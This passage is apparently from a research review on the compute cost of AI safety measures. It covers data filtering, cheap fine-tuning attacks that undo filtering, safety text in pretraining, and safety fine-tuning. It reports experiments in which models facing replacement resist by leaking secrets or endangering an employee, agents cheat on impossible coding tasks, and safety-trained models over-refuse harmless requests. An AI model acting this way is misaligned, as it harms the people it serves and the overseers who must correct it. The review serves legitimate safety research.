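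The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins. Finding those proteins was easier than finding dangerous text, because database records already include each protein's source organism. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it had for language models. In the largest model, though, most of the decline was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions of how mutations affect proteins from the influenza family barely got worse.

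Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than 0.5% of its pretraining compute, and cost about $47–79 in chip time. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but not by enough to deter an attacker.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in Deep Ignorance cost about $50. By the usual rule of thumb, that attack used about 13 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, close to the lower end of the range for the largest protein model. The language model hadn't fully recovered after the attack, so $50 is the cost of the attack and not of a complete reversal. Still, neither cost would be a serious obstacle to anyone who can fine-tune a model at all.

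Data is a more plausible obstacle. The protein attack used the sequences that the filter had removed, which are available in public databases. The attack on the language models used papers that experts had already gathered. An attacker interested in real weapons would have to find and organise accurate material, some of which may not be public. Filtering therefore protects best where good training data is scarce. Estimating its tamper resistance in dollars of compute leaves out data collection, which may be the attacker's largest expense.

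### Useful knowledge lost with the dangerous

The strongest practical objection to filtering is that it may reduce the model's abilities, the *L* in the cost formula. The keyword list in Deep Ignorance was designed to miss very little. On a test set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share was probably higher in the real corpus, where dangerous documents are rarer. The keyword list removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, while the classifier with an ordinary threshold would have removed 0.94%. The classifier therefore rated nearly nine in ten of the documents the list removed as more likely harmless than not.

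This is unsurprising given the list's terms, which include "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". Any two terms were enough to flag a document. A model trained without such documents might do fine on general tests and still be a poor assistant to a vaccine researcher. Shilov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Removing only biology articles from Wikipedia also made their model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

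More precise filters, such as token filtering, can reduce the loss. But some knowledge is both useful and dangerous, and no filter can separate the two. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping such knowledge and adding a special marker to hazardous sentences during continued pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it isn't. This keeps the model's knowledge up to date, but the dangerous knowledge is still in its parameters. Anyone who can download the model could presumably add the marker or train the refusals away, so the method is better suited to models that stay on the developer's servers.

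A developer with such a model could also filter the pretraining text and still give trusted users the knowledge it removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtered models use dangerous information well when it appears in the prompt. A company could keep a database of virology papers and let the model search it only when answering requests from approved laboratories. That would turn the main weakness of filtering into a form of access control, though each request would need a longer prompt.

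### Correcting a mistake

A developer whose filter removed too much can add the missing text later. Roland and colleagues tested this by training a model without the four special subjects, then fine-tuning small add-on modules on about 40 million tokens per subject. Performance was close to that of models that had seen the subject throughout pretraining, but it dropped when several modules were active together. Recovery also took few resources in the protein study, which supports the same conclusion.

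If the filter removes too little, the mistake is harder to fix and may require retraining the model, because starting to filter partway through doesn't help much. Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of training was over made filtering about ten times less effective. Repeating all of V3's pretraining would cost $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, compared with $12,000 for a classifier pass over a similar amount of text. That difference is a good reason to spend more on the filter and check it before training begins.

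Testing a filter on small models takes little compute. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, and it cuts this to 110 hours by testing new text in a short final stage of training on an existing model. This shortcut suits quality filters, which select text to add, but it wouldn't work for a filter that removes dangerous text if the existing model had already been trained on that text.

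Small tests can also mislead. *Ultra-FineWeb* reports that FineWeb-Edu beat its less filtered parent collection on one benchmark after 8 billion tokens, but lost to it on that benchmark and others after 380 billion. For danger filters, the knowledge gap widened with size in all three studies that measured it, so a small test may underestimate what the filter will achieve. But it can't show directly whether a large model has lost a dangerous ability, because small models don't have such abilities.

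### If developers stop filtering for quality

The case for a shared pass assumes that developers will keep filtering their text for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most training corpora, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

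The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. When text is scarce and compute is plentiful, discarding poor documents apparently wastes information that a large model could use.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to a collection of 240 trillion. They predict that training on the whole collection could beat training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. By Kaplan's figure, that is at least 10,000 times the compute for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the compute for training runs grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, reaching that level would take six or seven years. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude,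 so the true threshold could be quite different.

Losing the shared pass would hardly matter at that scale. A classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, with 395 million parameters, would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs to read all 240 trillion tokens, or 0.00002% of 10³⁰ FLOPs. Sharing the pass is worthwhile mainly for small models, where reading the corpus takes a noticeable share of the total compute.

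The more serious implication of this result is that a danger filter's mistakes could make a model less capable. Mohri and colleagues tested filters for quality, not danger, but if large models can learn from almost any text, every harmless document removed by mistake has some value. The models in Deep Ignorance could replace the removed 8% by repeating a little of the remaining text. A developer who had already trained on all the available text many times couldn't make up the loss so easily, and would have more reason to pay for a precise filter.

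It could also make missed documents more harmful. A model that can learn from shuffled words might pick up dangerous facts from fragments that a classifier would ignore, especially after reading them many times. The favourable trend with size comes from language models with at most 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that get past the filter.

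## Experiments on adding safety material during pretraining and mid-training

Developers can also make a model safer by adding text to its training data, such as harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, or stories about AI systems that behave well. The new documents replace others the model would have trained on, so training takes the same amount of compute and the added cost is mainly for producing the text.

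Another language model usually writes the safety text. Writing a token takes about as many FLOPs as reading one, so the formula for a filter that reads the corpus also applies here. A writer with *n* parameters that produces *S* tokens adds a fraction *nS*/3*ND* to training compute. If the writer is as large as the model being trained and safety text makes up 1% of the corpus, it adds 0.33%. It probably adds a larger share of chip time than of compute. The formula also leaves out the source documents that the writer reads and any drafts that the developer rejects.

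### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough early attempt in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, after scoring the text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rewrite documents scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the risks or the history. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned those dialogues into short articles on ethics, which they called moral education.

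To test how well each addition lasted, the team gave every model ordinary safety fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems and measured the success rate of attacks on it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average of nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
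| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | Not reported |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Before the mathematics training, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so a test at that point would not have shown the differences. The additions had no clear effect on average ability, and they didn't increase refusals in a separate test on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

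Filtering alone made the models easier to attack, which fits the earlier evidence that filtering is better at limiting a model's knowledge than its behavior.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text, covering about 5% of positions. SafeBeam, a decoding method, keeps several possible continuations of an answer, estimates how likely each is to lead to the marker, and discards the riskier half at every step. With the markers and SafeBeam, attack success after mathematics training was about 8%, compared with about 30% when the markers were introduced only during fine-tuning.

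However, SafeBeam adds compute every time the model is used. A later study by much of the same team ran it with ten continuations at once, which takes at least ten times the serving compute of ordinary decoding. The extra compute would equal the model's pretraining compute after about 200 billion tokens of serving. The reduction from 38.8% to 20% needs no extra serving compute, so it is more relevant to a developer looking for measures that add little compute.

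### The cost of producing the text

The rewritten corpus alone has over 100 billion tokens. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 26% of the compute needed to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Generating them would cost about $2,700 at $2 per GPU hour and the efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining, or $27,000 at a tenth of that efficiency.

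Scoring the documents may have taken more compute than rewriting them. The scoring combined a small classifier with Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. If Qwen processed all 600 billion tokens, it used about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than the 6.1 × 10²¹ needed for training. For a model this small, preparing the data therefore took substantial compute compared with training.

Writing the corpus takes a much smaller share of compute when the model being trained is large. For a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, writing the same 100-billion-token corpus would add 0.02% to training compute. Even if the corpus made up a sixth of all the training text, writing it with an 8-billion-parameter model would add only 0.4%. Maini and colleagues also released their datasets, and two later experiments described below reused them.

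Rewriting also limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes. While choosing a scorer, the team found that Llama 3.1 8B scored an article about motorised sunglasses 4, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". A filter would have deleted it. If a harmless article gets a low but nonzero score, rewriting it wastes a little compute but should preserve most of the information.

### When to start during pretraining

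The first of those later experiments, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. It introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model trained only on documents that the classifiers rated safe. The "never" model therefore trained only on filtered data, and the study has no untreated model for comparison.

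With standard decoding, which picks each token at random from the few most likely, base models were safest when safety material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training, and the filtered model was the least safe. Starting partway through also gave the best results after safety fine-tuning. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best in all three tests, probably because the model had more time to learn what the markers meant.

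The results were different for attacks that automatically search for a string of characters to break the model's refusals. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the other two under SafeBeam, but the starting point made no noticeable difference under standard decoding.

| Start of safety material | Average of seven ability tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
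|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Models given safety material earlier in training seem slightly more capable, but most of the gap between starting immediately and never starting comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Rewritten documents might preserve facts that a filter removes, though I wouldn't put much weight on that explanation because filtering barely changed the TriviaQA score in the original Safety Pretraining experiment.

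A model that starts on safety text earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. This is good news for developers who use standard decoding. If the mix after the starting point stays the same, starting 20% of the way through pretraining requires a fifth less safety text than starting at the beginning, and starting at 60% requires three-fifths less.

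Adding safety material early in training made harmful and harmless web text easier to tell apart with a linear probe on the model's final layer, especially when the training text included markers. A developer who plans to monitor the finished model with probes might therefore get a more accurate monitor without using more compute per token. The study tested this on web documents, so the result may not hold for users' conversations.

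### Safety reasoning in mid-training

Moving the safety material to mid-training reduces the amount of text needed much further. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 200 million tokens each, or 0.2% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training. The training data started from about 185,000 prompts in public datasets, 77% of them harmless. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document covering the goal, relevant facts, likely consequences and best response, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rejected poor examples.

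The same format covered mathematics problems and requests for help with crimes. The idea was that a model that learns to consider goals and consequences in general will also consider them when it gets a harmful request, rather than learning refusal as a separate habit.

The table gives the attack success rate, then average ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, generated the fine-tuning data for the models without mid-training, while the mid-trained models generated their own.

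| Training after pretraining | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% / 29.8% | 34.1% / 47.6% | 25.4% / 70.3% |
| Safety mid-training | 8.4% / 58.6% | 6.6% / 73.1% | 4.9% / 77.1% |
| Fine-tuning on safety and general data | 17.2% / 60.0% | 22.8% / 68.1% | 10.5% / 78.3% |
| Mid-training, then the same mix | 8.9% / 60.9% | 5.5% / 74.9% | 3.4% / 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning on general data only | 37.3% / 59.1% | 29.1% / 67.8% | 20.4% / 77.6% |
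| Mid-training, then general data only | 11.2% / 61.7% | 7.6% / 74.9% | 5.1% / 78.2% |

Comparing the first two rows greatly overstates the gain in ability, because an untuned base model often fails to answer in the expected form. The smallest base model scored 23.7% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing gives 25%, and 53.7% after mid-training. It probably didn't learn that much common sense from 200 million tokens. The tests also used a prompt from the team's own training setup, which the base models had not been trained on.

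The fairer comparison is between models that were both fine-tuned. When the fine-tuning data is mixed, mid-training adds 0.9 points of ability to the smallest model and 6.8 to the middle one, and takes 0.2 from the largest. The middle result is doubtful because its comparison model unexpectedly had a higher attack success rate after fine-tuning only on safety data than after fine-tuning on mixed data. Compared with base models fine-tuned on their own answers, mid-training adds 4.5 to 9.3 points, but part of that gap could reflect better fine-tuning data. It seems safe to conclude that this measure reduces ability little or not at all, but not that it makes models much more capable.

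The safety gain holds up better. It is smaller against fine-tuned models than against base models, but mid-training still cuts attack success by about half or more with mixed data. The gain is larger when fine-tuning includes no safety examples.

Some of this durability may come from the fine-tuning data, which each mid-trained model wrote for itself. Even the "general" examples could therefore reinforce the habit of thinking about consequences. When Zhao and colleagues replaced this data with data written by Claude, the average attack success rate across the three fine-tuning mixes rose from 9.2% to 11.9% for the smallest model and from 3.9% to 6.7% for the largest. These rates are still well below those of models without mid-training.

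The gain also persisted after a short run of reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-parameter model. When the run used only general prompts and no safety rewards, the ordinary model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower than with a mix of general and safety prompts, while the mid-trained model's was 1.4 points lower. The run used 5,000 prompts, far fewer than a commercial reasoning model would need, so it is weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

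### The compute for mid-training

Generating the text took three to five days for each model on a workstation with four GPUs, or about 290 to 480 GPU hours. Training took 4 to 14 hours on the same machine. Generating the text took at least five times as long as training, even though the models were small and wrote their own material. At $2 per GPU hour, generation and training together would cost at most about $1,100 for the largest model.

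The estimate leaves out the work of producing the reference answers, factual notes and analyses of consequences that came with the source prompts. The base models used this material when writing, and a developer who wanted to cover a new danger would have to produce it too.

Some of the computation looks avoidable. Training text written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the small models no safer after mixed fine-tuning than text they wrote themselves. Dropping the structured documents and training only on the reasoning and answers roughly halved the training tokens and made little difference to the results. The documents still helped the base model write its reasoning, so a developer would save training time but would still have to generate them.

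The proportion of harmful prompts in the mix matters more. With no harmful prompts, the attack success rate on the middle model was 47%. With only harmful prompts, it fell to zero, but the model refused 88% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. With 25% harmful prompts, both rates were below 10%.

It isn't clear that the method would work if the safety corpus were only a small part of a larger run, since in these experiments it made up the entire added training stage. A developer who mixed 200 million tokens of safety material into 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code would avoid a separate run but might get a weaker effect.

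The same reasoning data was much less effective when used for fine-tuning instead of mid-training. Attack success on the middle model stayed at 22.8%, compared with 7.5% with mid-training. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference must come from how the model was trained, not when. In mid-training, the model learned to predict every token, including those in the prompts, while in fine-tuning it learned to predict only the answers. This suggests that a developer may be able to improve a safety run without adding data.

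### Stories about well-behaved AI

In other experiments, researchers try to influence how a model expects an AI system to behave. Training data contains plenty of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. If a model learns from these texts how AI assistants act, it might act the same way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. They added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers in which an AI system faces a temptation and makes the right choice. These made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The researchers then asked each base model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of invented situations.

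| Training data | Harmful choices, situations used to write the documents | Harmful choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result for new situations is encouraging because the model couldn't have relied on documents about those cases. But the baseline score of 45% could mean that the ordinary model had almost no preference, since guessing between two options gives 50%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the documents taught a preference for safe actions than that ordinary web text had taught a preference for harmful ones.

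The advantage lasted through fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. But the documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow area begins to behave badly in others.

The average score across seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points. This drop is larger than the differences in the rewriting experiments, though Tice and colleagues call it a minimal safety tax. Scores on some individual tests fell further. Adding the documents throughout training lowered the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%, and adding them only late lowered the score for general knowledge (MMLU) from 53% to 47%. The team trained one model per setting, so chance may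 account for part of these drops.

Several models wrote the documents, and the largest open one had 32 billion parameters. Generating all 5.5 billion tokens about good behaviour with that model would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.5% of the training compute. The team added the text without removing anything, so training also took about 1% longer.

### A less encouraging test on a larger model

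OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents in a more realistic pipeline. The company trained two versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models, on about 340 million tokens of stories about either good or bad AI behaviour. A third version was not trained on any stories. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

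On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that might lead them to cheat, all three had similar average scores. Additional reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

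OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more noticeable to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised that, after fine-tuning, their model trained on bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. If OpenAI's explanation is right, taking care to write stories with good endings may be unnecessary.

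OpenAI tested only one kind of document and acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few. It also left out the safety training that a commercial model would receive, which might have strengthened or hidden the effect. Still, this is the experiment closest to how companies build reasoning models, and OpenAI found no meaningful benefit on realistic tasks.

### Explaining the rules before fine-tuning

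Another possibility is that stories about AI in general are too far from what the developer wants this particular model to do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents that discuss a model specification, a developer's description of how its model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations that followed the specification.

In a simple experiment, the documents a model was trained on before fine-tuning determined what it learned from the fine-tuning examples. The team fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations about cheese, which favoured cream cheese over Brie, for example. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper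 art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

In a more serious test, the team wrote a specification about self-preservation and generated 41 million tokens of documents about it. Two models with 32 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, then acted as a company's email agent and learned that the company might replace them. They could resist by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Training on the documents and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of such behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

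Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about seven GPU hours at the efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same level of safety. Qwen3 needed one-sixtieth as many without written reasoning and one-tenth as many with it. Needing fewer examples could lower the development tax, since they take effort to produce and check.

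The advantage may shrink when a developer does more fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. By then, both versions behaved badly too rarely for the test to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues used about an eighth as much text as OpenAI and found a far larger effect, so the amount of text probably isn't the main reason for OpenAI's negative result. Li and colleagues' documents prepared the model for fine-tuning on the same principles, and their specification directly addressed the motives that the test would provoke. OpenAI didn't follow its documents with matching fine-tuning, and its models went through reinforcement learning afterwards. An experiment that combined specification documents, matching fine-tuning and a long run of reinforcement learning would help show which difference matters.

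The wording of the specification also mattered. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Writing a good specification takes human work, but the amount doesn't depend on how many tokens a model later generates from it.

### False documents about biology

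Added text seems much less useful for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology documents during mid-training, but these often raised scores on the proxy questions. Even false text about virology contains the subject's vocabulary and shows which ideas are related, and that may be enough to help a model answer questions.

The rewriting in Safety Pretraining deliberately keeps the facts, so it would be a poor defence against someone trying to recover dangerous knowledge. The paper tests durability with a round of training on mathematics, which is much milder than a deliberate attack. If anyone can download a model's parameters, its developer would still need to filter out the most dangerous material. The developer can use one classifier pass for both measures, deleting documents with high danger scores and rewriting those with lower scores.

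### What a mistake costs at each stage

OpenAI chose mid-training for its experiment partly because developers can test the risks of a change there more easily than in pretraining. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make it possible to estimate the difference. Each of their full runs took about 20,000 H100 hours. They also trained versions that saw the safety documents only during mid-training, or only in a further run of 1 billion tokens at the very end, half of them synthetic. Dividing the hours in proportion to tokens gives a rough cost of starting again:

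| Where the safety text goes | Tokens to repeat after a mistake | Approximate H100 hours | Average ability after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and mid-training | 555 billion | 20,000 | 45% |
| Mid-training only | 50 billion | 1,800 | 47% |
| A short run at the end | 1 billion | 36 | 47% |

The ordinary model scored 49%. After fine-tuning, and without the extra prompt, the model that saw the documents throughout training made harmful choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only at the end. The short run therefore achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the synthetic text and less than 1% of the hours a restart would take. If each run had a one-in-twenty chance of needing to be repeated, the expected waste would be 1,000 hours for the full run and about 2 hours for the short one.

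Mistakes are quite likely with this kind of measure because the right mix is hard to predict. A developer who used too many harmful prompts in Safety Mid-Training would get a model that refuses nearly everything, but could correct the proportions and retrain the largest version in 14 hours. If the text itself were faulty, regenerating it would take several more days. In pretraining, the developer might not discover the same mistake until weeks into the run. Introducing the safety material 60% of the way through pretraining limits the loss somewhat, since the developer can return to a copy of the model saved at that point, but repeating the remaining 40% of V3's pretraining would still cost about $2.1 million at DeepSeek's assumed price.

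Mid-training also lets companies add safety material to a base model that someone else trained, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen3. The main argument for starting earlier is that the effect might last longer, but none of these experiments started early and then applied as much reinforcement learning as current reasoning models receive. Until one does, it makes sense to begin with a short run near the end of mid-training and test the model again after reinforcement learning.

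## Experiments on safety during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT is the usual example of fine-tuning that takes little compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs.

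The table shows how far test scores fell with reinforcement learning alone, and how far mixing in pretraining text restored them, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Passage questions with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
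| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples the recovery was less complete. DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing brought it back only to 15.2.

Mixing in pretraining examples took more compute than the reinforcement learning itself. For each of 256,000 prompts that the model answered, OpenAI added eight pretraining examples. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the added text took about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.4% of pretraining compute. OpenAI therefore used more compute during development to avoid a loss in performance. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model would have needed no extra text, but in tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the scores.

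InstructGPT is better evidence about teaching a model to follow instructions than about teaching it to refuse. OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to put helpfulness first, even for harmful requests. The resulting model was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic when asked to be offensive.

Since then, post-training has taken a growing share of compute, and much of it now teaches models to reason at length before answering. Safety training in the same stage can damage that ability soon after the developer has spent compute on building it.

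### The tax on reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that another team had made from an ordinary Qwen model. They fine-tuned all its parameters with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, which put the same short thought before every refusal, and SafeChain, which used long reasoning.

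| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The first three columns show scores on tests of competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science and general mathematics. AIME has only 30 questions, so a ten-point drop means three more wrong answers, but all three scores fell with both datasets.

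The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, or about $3 to $4 at $2 per GPU hour. SafeChain erased nearly a third of the gain from reasoning training, and DirectRefusal erased all of it and left the model 8 points below where it was before that training. If a safety run erased a third of what DeepSeek gained from the 147,000 GPU hours it spent on R1, it would in effect waste about 49,000 of those hours, however little compute the safety run itself used.

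Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability without making it safer. Fine-tuning LIMO, another reasoning model, on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same training lowered the score of a model distilled from R1 by only 1 point, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the second loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so the text resembled what the distilled model would have written itself.

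### Training a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's matrices, the addition is

$$\Delta W = BA$$

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. The narrow dimension is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training takes about a third fewer FLOPs, because the backward pass can skip the derivatives for the original parameters. Afterwards the developer can add *BA* to *W*, so there is no per-use cost.

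*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 4,000 attack prompts paired with safe answers. It also tested full fine-tuning with 12,000 ordinary examples mixed in.

| Model | Training | Attack success | MATH-500 | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.1% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
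| | Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| | Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

LoRA lowered scores by about a point or less on every test shown and still prevented most attacks. But on a third model, Mistral 7B, it lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points.

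Llama scored 9.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Mou and colleagues found that models in this condition often refused harmless requests, so the low score probably reflects refusals rather than lost knowledge. The two are equally unhelpful to a user, but the developer might be able to fix refusals more easily.

LoRA also suits repeated repairs. In a test that introduced new types of attack over three rounds, training a patch for each lowered attack success on Llama from 18.3% to 1.5%. The MMLU score fell by less than a point, and a score for conversation quality fell from 7.43 to 7.16. A developer who finds new attacks every month wouldn't have to rebalance a large training mix each time.

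To explain the small losses, Mou and colleagues compared the main directions on which the update and the original matrix act. The overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, even though LoRA changed the weights more in most layers. This fits Young's theory that adding safety reduces ability only slightly when its direction is perpendicular to the others. However, *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites a finding that safety and capability updates can't be separated linearly. The overlap could therefore vary with the model and the data.

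### Why the losses differ

Mou's comparison holds the data fixed and varies which weights are trained. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 10.8 points, while LoRA lowered it by 1. Huang's comparison holds the model and method fixed and varies the data. The average loss was 7 points with long reasoning and 31 with the fixed short thought used in DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt most on problems that need long working.

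The order of training probably matters too, though neither experiment isolates its effect. Huang and colleagues trained for safety after reasoning, without reasoning examples to maintain that ability, in what they call a simplified pipeline. They quote DeepSeek's account of R1, which describes a second round of reinforcement learning that trained helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. InstructGPT's pretraining text similarly helped maintain existing abilities.

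The models also differ in which abilities they could lose. Mou and colleagues tested models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, and they leave reasoning models to future research. Their result makes LoRA worth trying on a reasoning model, but it doesn't establish that the loss of ability would be as small.

Other teams have tried to reduce the safety tax by changing the data or protecting some of the weights. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off. The DirectRefusal data instead repeated one fixed thought 1,000 times, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes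 a comparison of remedies in which merging models worked best, though some loss of ability remained. Merging needs almost no training compute because it combines the parameters of two versions of a model.

Safety fine-tuning is therefore most likely to take little compute but substantially reduce a model's ability when a developer trains every parameter on refusals alone, after teaching the model to reason. The developer can discover this problem quickly. Training s1.1-32B on ten different mixtures would cost under $40 at the same price, plus the compute to test each result on long reasoning problems.

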